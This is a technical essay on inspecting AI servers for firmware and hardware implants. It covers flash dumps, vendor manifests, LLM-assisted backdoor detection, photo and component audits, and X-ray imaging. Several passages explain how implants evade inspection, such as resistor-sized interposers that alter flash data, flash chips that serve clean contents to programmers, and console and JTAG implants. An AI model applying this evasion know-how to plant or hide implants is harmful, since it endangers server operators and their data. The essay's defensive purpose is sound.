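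NVIDIA runs a public service that distributes these manifests for its GPUs, network adapters and switches. The IETF wiki page *nvidia endorsement distribution api* shows that the manifest for one firmware version of the ConnectX-7 network adapter contains a four-byte configuration value and four SHA-512 hashes. NVIDIA designed the manifests for attestation, so an inspector with a dump must find out exactly which bytes each hash covers before using it. Comparing the dump with the firmware itself is easier, and NVIDIA offers the ConnectX-7 firmware alongside the manifests, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

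GPUs are harder to check because a dump of the flash chip contains only part of the firmware. The driver on the server loads the rest into the GPU, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The inspector therefore has to check the driver's firmware files separately.

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service describes it as a single authoritative source outside the customer's possibly compromised network. That protects the reference from an attacker inside the cluster, but not from one inside NVIDIA. The company generates the GPU manifests during the same builds that produce the drivers and firmware, so if an attacker got malicious code into a build, the manifest would probably list that code as correct.

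Private databases cover more vendors. Eclypsium says the service it sells compares AI servers with more than 30 million known-good binaries from devices and analyzes firmware automatically, but its product page gives no detection or false alarm rates. A match shows that somebody has seen the file before and judged it good. A file with no match may be an implant or a release that the company has not collected yet.

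### Using AI to examine a suspect release

If the vendor's release may itself be compromised, an analyst can compare it with the previous release and check whether the changes make sense. This used to take too much expert time to do routinely. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (Udeshi, Putrevu et al., 2025) describes a system that automates it. The system matches the functions in the old and new programs and discards the identical ones. A language model then describes each change and rates how sensitive it is, based on factors such as whether it opens network connections or reads passwords. Finally, a model examines the highest-rated functions and judges whether the update is malicious.

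The researchers tested this on 98 updates of six open-source programs, each in one clean version and three versions with added malware. The best setup gave GPT-5 mini the developers' list of changes and caught 64% of the malicious updates. Of the updates it flagged, 98% were malicious, but this figure would be lower if malware were less common than in the test, where three quarters of the cases contained it. The published results imply roughly 4 to 9 false alarms among the 98 clean updates. In a separate test on the XZ backdoor, the larger GPT-5 classified the update as malicious, while GPT-5 mini, using its own descriptions, classified it as benign.

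AI can also search a program for backdoors without an earlier version to compare it with. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark for this in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, using network software such as web and login servers. In the results in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest detection score, 49%, but Gemini also raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs. A version of GPT-5.2 Codex detected 46% with no false alarms. Newer models probably do better. Neither benchmark used BMC or BIOS images, so the rates for server firmware could be quite different.

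Such tools are much more useful after hashing than in place of it. A model with a 17% false alarm rate that examined all 270,000 dumps from the cluster separately would raise about 46,000 false alarms. But if each of the 27 chips in a server has three firmware versions across the cluster, there are only 81 distinct sets of fixed code to examine, and the same rate gives about 14 false alarms. To deal with false alarms, Dolan-Gavitt makes the model supply evidence that ordinary software can check. For firmware, this might be a trigger that makes the suspected backdoor run on an isolated test server.

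## What can a clean flash dump miss?

A dump records what one chip sent to a programmer at one time. It can match the golden image even when the server runs different code, because the processor may not receive the same bytes as the programmer, and some malicious code is never stored on the chip.

### A part that changes data on its way to the BMC

Trammell Hudson, a firmware researcher, built the best-known example of an implant that changes data after it leaves the flash chip. Hudson built it after Bloomberg alleged in October 2018 that spies had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro server boards. On the board Hudson studied, data from the BMC's flash chip passes through a resistor of about 1.2 square millimetres. Hudson's December 2018 talk, *Modchips of the State*, describes an interposer that replaces the resistor and changes some of the bits passing through.

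The resistor has only two contacts, so the implant has no power supply, no clock signal and no access to the addresses that the BMC requests. It runs on the current in the data line, works out the clock rate from the data, and finds its position by matching patterns that mark the start of files. It can turn ones into zeros by briefly disconnecting the line, but it can't turn zeros into ones. This is enough to insert a file, because blank flash reads as all ones and the writable region of this BMC's chip is mostly blank. As the BMC loads the region, the implant changes bits in the blank part of the data to form a file that replaces a network settings script the BMC runs at startup.

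None of this changes the flash chip, so an inspector who checks that the unused space contains only FF bytes will find nothing wrong. The programmer also reads the chip in a different pattern than a BMC does when it starts, so the read doesn't trigger the implant.

Even recording the signals at the flash chip during startup would miss the implant, because the implant changes the data further along the wire. The inspector would have to record the signals at the BMC's contacts, which are solder balls underneath it. Replacing the flash chip doesn't remove the implant either, although the implant may stop working if the new firmware is laid out differently.

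Hudson's prototype was far from a usable implant. In the live demonstration, the BMC was an emulator and the inserted script only printed a message. The physical version had a programmable chip hanging off the side of the board. Hudson told the audience that it worked about one time in eight, but corrected this to about one in 80 in the written version. Its failures didn't usually crash the BMC, which would help to hide it. Hudson argued that a small processor would easily fit in the resistor's space and that the rest was ordinary engineering. That is plausible for a well-funded attacker, but Hudson demonstrated only the principle.

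Such a part would still leave physical evidence. When an audience member suggested measuring the voltage across the resistor, Hudson agreed that the implant would change it. An X-ray could show a chip where there should be a resistor. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) discusses looking for changes in the impedance of a board's power network, but this implant has no power or ground connection and might barely affect that impedance.

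If the BMC verified signatures, it would reject firmware whose code had been altered, but an implant could still change the settings region, which the manufacturer can't sign because the owner has to be able to edit it. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2025), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, argue that signature verification would defeat the attack however small the implant was, but they describe a version that changes the code. Hudson's prototype changed the settings region. The BMC could protect that region with a check based on a secret key of its own, as Harrison and colleagues recommend for stored data in general, but the BMC in the demonstration didn't have one.

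More recent work shows that interposers on flash wiring can be reliable. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) used a cheap interposer to block updates to a security counter in a laptop's flash chip, which cut the time to guess a four-digit Windows PIN from 69 days to 40 hours.

### A flash chip that gives the programmer clean contents

The flash chip itself may also be the implant. *State considered harmful* (Rutkowska, 2015) points out that data read from a flash chip is only as trustworthy as the chip. An external programmer bypasses the server's software, but it still relies on the chip to output what it stores.

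Peter Bosch and Hudson demonstrated in 2019 that flash contents can change between reads. They attacked Boot Guard, an Intel feature that verifies the BIOS's signature before the processor runs it. Bosch noticed that a Lenovo laptop fetched some of the code from flash again after verifying it. Bosch and Hudson built a device that supplied the genuine code for the check, different code for the later fetch, and then the genuine code again. According to Bosch's account on pbx.sh, the laptop started normally and the measurements in its security chip were unchanged. Intel responded by making its reference firmware copy all code into memory and stop using the flash after that. This protects the processor from receiving different code on a later read, but it doesn't protect an inspector who reads the flash with an external programmer.

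The first version of the device required modifying the motherboard, and a later one clipped on. TechCentral.ie's *Intel firmware boot verification bypass enables low-level backdoors* (2019) reported that Hudson had also designed an emulator the size of a real flash chip that, with some plastic coating, could pass a visual inspection. Bosch estimated that an experienced attacker could swap the chip in 15 to 20 minutes.

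To deceive an inspector, a malicious flash chip would have to detect whether an external programmer or the server was reading it. This doesn't look difficult, because a programmer normally reads from address zero straight to the end, while a booting computer jumps between addresses. In *spispy*, an account of a flash emulator, Hudson shows that an Intel chipset first reads a few bytes at a fixed position to confirm that a valid chip is present, and that other parts of the system then read their own sections. The malicious chip could output clean contents unless it detected that sequence.

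Hudson's emulator had started laptops, desktops and a few servers, so a fake chip can satisfy a processor in practice. In 2019, it did not yet support some of the read commands that one server's BMC used. Such a chip could plausibly fool a flash programmer too, but the two researchers demonstrated their attack against a laptop's startup checks, not against an inspector.

A second dump wouldn't help, because it would also be clean. Recording the flash chip's output during startup would help, because in this case the chip itself sends the altered bytes, and the inspector can compare them with the dump. Timing might also reveal the implant. Hudson's emulator produced its first bit a few nanoseconds later than the genuine chip did, though a better design could presumably remove the delay. The surest remedy is to replace the chip with a new one that the inspector has bought and programmed separately,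 which removes the implant even if nobody identifies it.

Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) notes that genuine flash packages can contain different memory or internal wiring from one unit to the next. This makes X-rays harder to interpret, because an unfamiliar interior needs an explanation but doesn't prove tampering.

Memory cards and similar storage are riskier than plain SPI flash because they contain a controller that runs its own firmware. *On Hacking MicroSD Cards* (2013) showed that outsiders could run code on the controllers of some cards, so a card can appear to behave one way while doing something else.

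### Firmware that the programmer can't reach

The estimate of 27 flash chips in a DGX B300 leaves out parts with internal storage, such as power supplies. A clip can't reach that storage, and inspectors may not be able to read it through the chip's debug connection either. NCC Group's *Microcontroller Readback Protection* explains that microcontrollers with internal flash commonly have a setting that blocks outside reading, which manufacturers use to protect their code from copying.

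Researchers can sometimes get past this by opening the chip. *One Exploit to Rule them All?* (2020) examined the GD32 family of microcontrollers, whose flash is a separate piece of silicon inside the chip package. The researchers attached thin wires to the connection between the flash and the rest of the chip and captured the firmware as it passed. The firmware was scrambled, so they also had to work out how to unscramble it. This is feasible for one suspicious part, but hardly for every power supply in a cluster.

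Hudson reported finding that firmware in parts such as power supplies could be used to run code on the BMC, but gave no details, so it is unclear which servers this would affect. If a B300 had a similar weakness, an implant in any one of its twelve power supplies could take over the BMC after each start without changing the BMC's flash. The cluster has 120,000 of these power supplies.

The practical options for such parts are to replace them with units from another source, rewrite their firmware, or rely on attestation where the part supports it. Rewriting is the weakest option if the old firmware installs the update, because an implant can fake the installation, as iLOBleed did.

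The main processors are less of a worry as a place to store code. Rutkowska found in 2015 that Intel's processors contained no rewritable flash, only fuses, which seemed able to store very short secrets at most. Other chips could conceal more. *Investigation of Data Deletion Vulnerabilities in NAND Flash Memory Based Storage* (2020) argues that a manufacturer could add hidden memory cells that respond only to secret commands, though the study did not build any. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) suggests a partial check for hidden working memory, which uses non-destructive infrared imaging to put an upper bound on how many bits a block of memory can hold.

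An attacker who changes a chip's circuits may not need to store any code. Margin Research cites a University of Michigan proof of concept so small that probably only detailed microscopy of the opened chip would reveal it. Harrison and colleagues consider such attacks much less likely than attacks on boards, because the features an attacker must alter are a hundred to a million times larger on a board than on a chip. They advise taking chip attacks seriously when a highly critical system faces a hostile state, and a large AI cluster may well be such a case.

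### Implants on console and debug connections

Hudson thought the serial console was a much easier way into a BMC than changing its flash data. Many BMCs have this console, a simple text connection that engineers use in the factory. On the Supermicro firmware and on another major manufacturer's board, anyone who pressed Enter at the console got full control without a password. A small chip wired to the console could do the same, without the difficult timing that the interposer needs.

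Two experiments support this. Sophos News' *Soldering spy chips inside firewalls is now a cheap hack, shows researcher* (2019) describes how Monta Elkins soldered a chip 5 millimetres square next to a firewall's serial port. When the firewall started, the chip imitated an administrator, triggered the password recovery feature and created a new account. In Bulletproof's *Tech Talk*, a security tester wired a cheap microcontroller board to the unused console contacts of a retired Dell PowerEdge server and had full remote control of its BMC about two minutes after switching the server on. The tester thought a chip no more than 2 millimetres across could do the same, but didn't build one. The attack required the BMC to have a network route to the attacker's computer.

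Debug connections are even more powerful. JTAG, the most common type, lets an engineer pause a processor and edit its memory. In *The Tao of Hardware, The Te of Implants*, FitzPatrick used it to change the login program of a running computer. The design used a microcontroller found on boards that cost under $5, and recreated a device from a leaked catalogue of American spying tools. FitzPatrick also used a malicious expansion card to alter a router's operating system in memory.

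A dump looks clean after attacks like these if the attacker changes only working memory, which loses its contents when the inspector disconnects the power. The Dell attack worked this way, keeping its program in temporary storage. Elkins's approach would be easier to catch on a server, because a new BMC account is normally stored in the writable part of the flash, where a careful analyst would question it. If the flash holds no trace, the inspector has to find the added part by examining the board, especially around contacts that should be empty. Watching the BMC's network traffic is less dependable because, as Hudson pointed out, a BMC can insert code into the main processor's memory and send stolen data out through the server's normal connections.

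Some added hardware involves neither flash nor a console. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets through interposers placed between memory modules and their slots. The attacker has to install them in person, so a well-guarded data center offers some protection, but little against a server altered before it arrived.

### An implant that arrives after the inspection

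Even a perfect reading can't show whether the flash will still be clean the next day. Harrison and colleagues make this point about all tests that examine a board at one moment.

*Interdiction in Practice* (2019) demonstrated tampering that an intelligence service could carry out on an intercepted parcel. The researchers changed the configuration of a programmable chip inside an encrypted USB drive so that they could later recover everything its owner had stored. A factory inspection would have missed this change because it was made afterwards. Inspecting servers on arrival can catch tampering during shipping, but they need another inspection after each repair. A skilled attacker can easily get around tamper-evident seals, according to Bosch in the article that TechCentral.ie carried.

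Remote attacks can happen at any time. If an operator reads each server's flash once a year, an implant written at a random moment will run for six months on average before the next reading. An attacker who knows the schedule could also restore the genuine firmware before a reading and reinfect the server afterward, so inspections should be unannounced.

A permanent monitor would shorten the gap. Boot Security Mastery Conference's *Flashkeeper* (2026) presents a small flexible circuit board that an owner attaches on top of a PC's flash chip. One version has a programmable chip that can verify the flash contents while the computer runs. This version would still miss Hudson's interposer, which changes the data after it leaves the flash chip.

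### Flash read-out and the four kinds of implant

The table assumes that the inspector has a clean golden image and examines every region of the dump.

| Implant | Result of flash read-out | What the result depends on | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered flash contents | Found | The inspector must read the affected chip after the change; a clip can't reach flash inside other parts | Repeated readings; replacement or attestation for parts with internal flash |
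| Replaced flash chip | Sometimes found | Altered code or a wrong identity code exposes it, but the chip may output clean contents to a programmer | Recording the chip's output during startup; X-ray |
| Added part | Sometimes found | It shows up only if it changes stored data, for example by adding an account | Photographs; component audit; X-ray |
| Altered circuitry inside a chip | Not found | The flash contents don't change | Microscopy of the opened chip |

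## What can photographs and component audits find?

An implant that leaves the flash contents unchanged still has to sit somewhere on the board. Hudson's interposer took the place of a resistor, and Elkins soldered a chip next to a serial port. An inspector can look for such parts by comparing photographs of the board with those of a golden board, or by checking each part against the bill of materials. Comparing photographs shows that a part has changed, even if the inspector doesn't know what it does. An audit requires more knowledge of the design, but it lets the inspector question a part that appears on every board, including the golden one.

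### Comparing a board with a golden board

Mehta, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Big Hack Explained*, review methods of imaging circuit boards for security. Jessurun, Dizon-Paradis and colleagues (2022), in *FPIC*, describe the problems they met while photographing nearly 100 boards. For a server, their advice leads to roughly this procedure:

1. Disconnect the power and take the board out of the chassis, because the underside usually carries parts too. Remove covers, plug-in cards, stickers and heat sinks.
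2. Fix the camera to a stand and light the board the same way every time. Photograph a color card whenever the camera moves, so that software can correct the colors. A two-second shutter delay reduces shake, and a polarizing filter reduces glare from shiny coatings.
3. Photograph both sides, and record the board's serial number and revision.
4. Align each picture with the matching picture of the golden board. Software finds the same landmarks in both, such as mounting holes, then shifts, rotates and stretches one picture until they coincide.
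5. Compare the two pictures and mark every place where a shape, color or piece of lettering differs.
6. Have a person examine each mark, under a microscope if necessary, and decide whether dust, lighting, normal variation or a changed part explains it.
7. X-ray or remove any part that nobody can explain.

The first step is probably the most work in an AI server, but an inspector who leaves the heat sinks on the GPU modules can't see much of the most valuable board in the machine. Jessurun and colleagues point out that covered areas help an attacker because almost any part added there will go unnoticed. They suggest using X-rays where a cover has to stay on.

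The camera is less of a limit. Jessurun and colleagues used a Nikon D850, whose pictures are about 8,250 pixels wide. If a board half a metre wide fills the frame, each millimetre spans about 16 pixels, and a resistor like the one Hudson replaced covers roughly 300 pixels. This is enough to see that a part is there, but often too little to read its lettering. Closer pictures show more detail, but software must then stitch them together, and the joins can create false differences.

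This method should work well against crude tampering, such as a stray wire or a chip on pads that are empty on the golden board. A chip soldered on top of another can be harder to see from directly above. Mehta and colleagues describe structured light imaging, which helps with this by projecting a pattern onto the board and calculating the height of the surface from how the pattern bends. It can resolve differences of about 2.5 micrometres.

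Neither technique can distinguish a genuine resistor from an implant in an identical package, or show a part buried inside the board itself.

### Where the reference comes from

Mehta and colleagues distinguish between manufacturers, who have the design files, the bill of materials and often a golden board, and end users, who usually have none of these. A cluster operator is an end user, although one that buys 10,000 servers at once has more bargaining power than most. Judging a part without a genuine example is hard because, as Harrison and colleagues note, data sheets rarely describe its appearance in enough detail.

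A single golden board is also a weak reference, because clean boards differ slightly in the placement, shade and lettering of their parts. An operator with many identical servers can learn the normal range of variation from their boards. *Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning on AOI Imaging* (Weiss, 2025) describes a system that does this with 20 to 100 boards of each design. Like comparing firmware among machines, this method fails if every board carries the same implant.

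Design files can reveal that case because they come from the company that designed the board, which is often not the company that assembled it. They show where every part and connection should be, but not what a genuine part looks like under the inspector's camera, so an operator would ideally have both the files and photographs.

In September 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a framework for hardware bills of materials, which gives vendors a common way to tell buyers what their products contain. The framework is voluntary, so an operator who wants such a list still has to negotiate for it. For an audit, the contract should also require each part's position on the board, the approved substitutes and a notice of every later design change. Without those notices, the inspector will keep flagging parts that the vendor replaced on purpose.

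### Auditing each part

Every position on a board has a short label, usually printed next to it, such as R101 for a resistor, C12 for a capacitor or U8 for a chip. For each position, the auditor checks whether it should be filled, whether the part has the right size and markings, whether the part is an approved version, and what the part does in the circuit. Working out what a part does takes an engineer who can read the design.

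The printed labels are not always reliable. On crowded boards, designers sometimes group labels in an open area away from their parts. Jessurun and colleagues also found an "L", which normally means an inductor, printed next to what was clearly a resistor. Using the coordinates in the design files avoids most of these problems.

Identifying small parts is harder. Many capacitors have no markings, and Jessurun and colleagues show a temperature sensor, two inductors, a noise filter and a capacitor that look so alike that a non-expert could easily confuse them. The auditor can confirm the position, size and color of such a part, but has to measure it to learn what it is.

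Most discrepancies probably have a dull explanation:

| Finding | Innocent explanations | Reasons for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Extra part | Late design change; factory repair | It touches the BMC's flash, console or debug connections, and no change notice mentions it |
| Missing part | Optional feature that the buyer did not order; damage in handling | Its absence turns on something that the design turns off, such as a debug port |
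| Substituted part | Approved alternative; supplier's labelling mistake | Unknown maker, or a difference on only one board |
| Added wire | Factory repair | It joins circuits that the design keeps apart |

Weiss gives examples from real production. Factory records listed one small component as a Panasonic part because a supplier had mislabelled it, but the pictures showed that it came from Vishay. A microcontroller came from a different manufacturer than the one on the bill of materials. Another part matched nothing in the reference set, and a manual check found that it was unauthorized or counterfeit. The system also flagged a wire added after production. Weiss thinks the wire was probably meant to override the circuit's behavior or open a backdoor, but doesn't say who added it or what it did.

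### Apple's reported audit

According to The Information, a technology news site, Apple at one point had staff photograph server motherboards and note what each chip did and why it was supposed to be there. The site's unnamed source said Apple had long suspected that unknown parties were intercepting its servers during shipping and adding chips and firmware. Apple declined to comment. *Apple May Be Worried a Secret Security Threat Lurks in Its Servers* (Hackett, 2016), which relays the report, doesn't mention the staff finding any implants or how many boards they checked.

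The report also said that designing its own boards would be Apple's surest protection against extra chips. Apple now builds its own AI servers and images their components before they go into service. An owner that designs the board has the bill of materials and knows the purpose of every part, which makes the audit much easier.

If the 2016 account is accurate and the staff checked only chips, they would have skipped most of the parts on the board. *PCB-MC* (Villa, Gibson and Talavera, 2026) labelled 117,091 parts in photographs of 197 kinds of board. About 6% were chips, while 83% were resistors and capacitors. Chips are a sensible place to start because there are few of them and most have markings, but checking only chips would miss an implant disguised as a resistor.

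### Why a bare count fails

Counting the parts on a board is much faster than identifying them, and it would catch an attacker who adds one. Counting fails if the attacker replaces a genuine part with the implant, as Hudson did, because the total stays the same. Counting resistors, capacitors and chips separately doesn't help either if the implant looks like a resistor. Mehta and colleagues note that replacing one resistor or capacitor on the right connection can be enough for an attack. The server would probably still pass an ordinary functional test, because an implant like Hudson's interferes only at chosen moments.

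An attacker can also use positions that the factory left empty. Villa and colleagues marked 9,435 of these in their photographs, about one for every 12 fitted parts. At that rate, a 4,000-part board would have more than 300 sets of bare pads, many of them probably there for optional features. An implant on one of these would look as though it belonged. Counting the parts would reveal it only if the inspector knew the exact total for that version of the board. Checking each position against the bill of materials would reveal it without that total, because the bill lists the position as empty.

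### How many alarms does one clean board raise?

A current AI server board probably has several thousand parts, but published figures are only a rough guide. Jessurun and colleagues photographed a board with about 1,500 visible parts, and Harrison and colleagues give a range of tens to thousands for boards in general. NVIDIA's *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories* gives a total of 1.2 million parts for the GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. That is about 133,000 for every eight GPUs, but this covers many boards and presumably includes cables, screws and other hardware.

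Suppose that each of the 10,000 servers has one main board with 4,000 parts, and that the comparison wrongly flags each genuine part with the same small probability. If the errors are independent, the results are as follows:

| False alarm rate per part | Alarms on one clean board | Clean boards with at least one alarm | Alarms across 10,000 boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | Nearly all | 200,000 |
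| 0.1% | 4 | 98% | 40,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 33% | 4,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.04 | 4% | 400 |

A system that correctly passes 99.9% of genuine parts would therefore still flag almost every clean board. To clear most boards without human review, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,000 genuine parts.

Approved substitute parts add to the false alarms if the reference doesn't include them. Suppose that 400 of the 4,000 positions have an approved alternative, and that a typical board uses the alternative in 80 of them. Compared with a golden board that has the first-choice part in every position, a clean board shows 80 real but harmless differences. A 0.5% error rate adds about 20 false ones, so the inspector has about 100 to examine.

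Adding the substitutes to the reference removes the 80, but it also gives an attacker more appearances to copy, so the inspector should record which version each board has. Factories load small parts from reels of thousands, so a substitute usually appears on a long run of boards. A substitute that appears on only one board deserves closer inspection.

Photographing the board twice, with the light in a different place, would remove many of the other alarms, because dust and reflections change between pictures. The 20 alarms would fall to 0.1 if the errors in the two pictures were completely independent. The actual reduction will be smaller, since a slightly crooked part looks crooked in both, but it would still save a lot of work.

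The operator can also check fewer parts. An implant that attacks the BMC has to connect to something useful, such as the BMC's flash, console, debug port or management bus. If 100 parts sit on those connections, a 0.5% error rate produces an average of one false alarm for every two boards, so an engineer has time to measure any part that looks odd. This leaves the rest of the board unchecked, including the power circuits, but it covers the places where the known demonstrations worked.

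### Tests of automated inspection

An operator inspecting thousands of boards needs software to do most of the comparing. Much of the research has focused on training software to recognize ordinary parts. FPIC, a dataset that Jessurun and colleagues released in 2022, contains roughly 260 photographs of computer, server, audio and other boards, with more than 71,000 labels on parts and lettering. It had far more distinct labelled parts than any earlier public collection. The labels mark genuine parts, not implants, so FPIC can help train an inspection system but can't be used to measure how often that system would detect an implant.

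Researchers had already tried to supply malicious examples. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020) describes software that generates large numbers of board designs containing malicious circuits. The team also built a board with a sample of these circuits, but studied it using side-channel measurements, which pick up indirect electrical effects, rather than photographs.

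Piliposyan and Khursheed (2022), in *Computer Vision for Hardware Trojan Detection on a PCB*, came closer to what an operator needs to know. They used a cheap camera and a photographic tent to photograph boards with added malicious parts, and trained a neural network to compare pairs of images. It correctly classified boards with these implants 95.6% of the time on average. But the implants covered 4 to 280 square millimetres, while the resistor that Hudson replaced covers about 1.2. A replaced part is also harder to spot than an added one.

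Weiss reports much better figures: fewer than 1% of anomalies missed and a false alarm rate below 0.5%. Weiss works for Cybord, which sells this kind of inspection, and the data are not public. Weiss also doesn't say whether the rates apply to parts or to whole boards. For the 10,000 boards in the example, each with 4,000 parts, a 0.5% rate would mean 50 false alarms if it applies per board and 200,000 if it applies per part. The figures are also hard to interpret because, on clean factory pictures, the step that locates the parts missed about 4% of them, which would be 160 parts per board.

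Recent academic results are less encouraging, but they come from harder or different tasks. Villa and colleagues tested whether software could find missing parts on types of board it had not seen in training. Standard detectors missed 87% to 93% of the missing parts, and the best method, which first proposed likely places and then checked each one, missed 75%. Four methods that learn what normal boards look like and flag anything unusual found none. Villa and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an aligned reference picture for each design. A cluster operator has thousands of boards of the same design and can supply that reference, so detection rates would probably be much higher in a cluster. The results suggest that a good reference improves detection more than a better model does.

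General AI models that can interpret pictures could reduce the number of marks that a person has to check. *UniPCB* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,581 images and 23,359 questions about parts and manufacturing defects. The team scored each model on how well it located its targets, with 100 meaning that it found them all and marked nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the general models, at 23.6, while a smaller model that the team had trained on circuit boards scored 51.1. Gemini also answered 76% of one set of multiple-choice questions correctly, so it seems to have been much better at answering questions about defects than at locating them. The general models date from 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

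Like most of this research, UniPCB concerns manufacturing defects. *From Full Boards to Tiny Defects* (2026) does too, and contains 230 high-resolution photographs showing six kinds of fault in the copper, including broken tracks and short circuits. Finding these faults takes some of the same skills as finding an implant, especially noticing small differences in a large picture. But an attacker can deliberately choose a part that looks right and put it where parts normally go, so a method that scores well on accidental defects could still detect few implants.

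Harrison and colleagues criticize research on board tampering more broadly because each team usually tests its methods on its own examples, and very few have measured how subtle a realistic attack can be. This makes it hard to compare methods or predict how they would perform against a capable attacker.

An operator could get a more relevant figure by running its own test. Engineers would put harmless dummy implants on some spare boards, including some that replace resistors near the BMC, and mix these boards with clean ones before a routine inspection. If 30 boards were altered and the inspectors found them all, the operator could be 95% confident that the detection rate for that kind of implant was above 90%. The share of clean boards wrongly flagged would give the false alarm rate.

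## What do X-rays and electrical measurements add?

X-rays pass through plastic, ceramic and fibreglass, so they can often reveal implants that a camera misses, such as one disguised as a resistor or hidden inside the board. Electrical measurements can also reveal hidden parts, because anything an attacker connects to a circuit slightly changes how the circuit responds to a test signal. Both methods need more expensive equipment than photography and usually take more time, so they are most useful for checking suspicious parts and small samples of servers.

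### How an X-ray picture forms

An X-ray machine has a source on one side of the board and a detector on the other. Solder and copper absorb more of the rays than plastic or silicon, so they stand out in the image. The share of rays that gets through a material is e^(−μx), where x is the thickness and μ depends on the material and the energy of the rays. For copper at 100 kiloelectronvolts, an energy within the range of ordinary industrial machines, μ is about 4.1 per centimetre. A board with 20 solid copper layers, each 35 micrometres thick, contains 0.7 millimetres of copper and lets 75% of the rays through. A copper heat sink 1 centimetre thick lets 1.6% through, and 10 centimetres of copper blocks practically all of them.

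A flat X-ray is a single picture from one direction. It takes seconds, but all the layers of the board and the parts on both sides overlap in the image. Shimadzu's *An Example Observation of a Large Mounted Circuit Board Using Xslicer SMX-6000* (2018), a note from an X-ray machine manufacturer, recommends flat X-rays for quick checks and CT for boards whose dense parts make flat X-rays hard to interpret.

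For CT, the machine turns the object and takes hundreds or thousands of X-ray images. Software calculates the density at each point, so the inspector can view the board one thin slice at a time. Circuit boards are awkward to scan this way because when a board is edge-on to the source, the rays must cross its whole width, including long stretches of copper. According to *A square cross-section FOV rotational CL (SC-CL) and its analytical reconstruction method* (2024), the limited space inside the machine and the limited energy of the source make it hard to get precise CT images of flat objects.

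Laminography tilts the axis of rotation so that the X-rays always cross the board's thin dimension. *Laminography as a tool for imaging large-size samples with high resolution* (2024) reports better images of flat, absorbing samples with less radiation damage, and cites a team that used the technique on an ordinary industrial CT scanner. But the tilted scan misses some viewing angles, so details smear in depth. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LaminoDiff*, explain that features then leak from one layer of the image into the next. This can hide which layer a trace is on, or whether a via (a metal-lined hole that connects layers) is continuous.

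### What X-rays show that a camera can't

X-rays can show the copper traces on the board's inner layers, which an inspector can compare with the design files to look for added or missing connections. They can also reveal a part hidden between the layers. According to Mehta and colleagues, Bloomberg's disputed 2018 story claimed that some of the malicious chips were embedded in the board's fibreglass. X-rays also show the solder balls under a chip with a ball grid array, and any stray wire or thin part among them.

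The fine wires that connect a chip's silicon to the outside of its package are often the clearest sign of what the package contains. An ordinary surface-mounted resistor is a ceramic block with metal ends and a thin resistive film, whereas an implant like Hudson's needs silicon and connections to it. An X-ray needs high magnification to show those connections. Asadi's *X-ray Tomography Applications for Electronics* shows scans of two chips with wires 24 to 31 micrometres thick, made with pixels of about 5 micrometres. At that scale, a detector 1,000 pixels wide would cover only about 5 millimetres, so the inspector has to examine one small part at a time.

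### A CT scan of a small board

In *Non-destructive PCB Reverse Engineering Using X-ray Micro Computed Tomography* (2015), Asadizanjani, Shahbazmohamadi and colleagues scanned two boards with a Zeiss Versa 510, a laboratory CT machine. The first board, which they had designed themselves, measured 10 by 15 centimetres and had four copper layers. The machine could image an area about 5 centimetres square at a time, so they scanned six overlapping areas and joined the results. Each pixel was 49.2 micrometres wide, and each scan used 3,201 X-ray images with exposures of 1.2 to 7.2 seconds.

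The scan captured all the traces and vias. When the team compared it with the design files, they could clearly see which vias connected to an inner layer and which passed through without connecting to it.

The paper lists a total time of 4.23 hours, but this can't cover all six areas, because 19,206 pictures at 1.2 seconds each would take 6.4 hours. Slides by Asadi, from the same group, give nine hours for a board imaged with the same settings but half as many pictures, at 1.5 hours per area. They also give 18 hours for a commercial board that needed 12 areas.

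The second board in the 2015 study was a commercial one with six layers. Its solder and metal connectors caused false patterns in the images, so the team removed the parts with a hot air gun, scanned the board again, and recovered the layout of all six layers from more than 60 gigabytes of data. Removing the parts works for copying a design, but an inspector can't do that to a server that has to go back into use. It would also remove any implant soldered to the surface.

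Server boards are much larger, and at nine hours per 150 square centimetres, one measuring 50 by 40 centimetres would take five days to scan. It also wouldn't have room to turn at those settings, because the source was only 20 centimetres from the board. An inspector would do better to scan only the area around the BMC's flash chip, which would take about an hour and a half if the machine could hold the board.

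| | Flat X-ray | CT | Laminography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | One | Hundreds or thousands | Hundreds or thousands, with the axis tilted |
| Time | Seconds | About 1.5 hours for a 5-centimetre square at 49 micrometres | Probably similar to CT for the same number of pictures |
| Board size | Large boards, one section at a time | Small boards or single parts | Large, flat boards |
| Separation of layers | None | Good | Some blurring between layers |

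Mehta and colleagues list X-ray imaging at hours per image and $1,000 to $6,000. The time is reasonable for CT, but the price is far too low for a complete scanner. They give the same price, from the same seller, for neutron imaging, which normally needs a reactor or particle accelerator, so the figure probably covers only a detector. A cabinet that takes flat X-rays of boards realistically costs about tens of thousands of dollars, and a laboratory CT scanner costs several hundred thousand or more. For comparison, Asadi gives a price of $750,000 for a laser tool that opens chip packages.

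### What X-rays miss or damage

Solid copper layers and large solder joints can hide small details behind them. CT also produces false patterns where dense and light materials meet. One cause is beam hardening. Metal absorbs the lower-energy X-rays first, so the remaining beam penetrates more easily and the software miscalculates the density. Scanning a golden board with the same settings helps identify these patterns, because many of them should appear in both scans.

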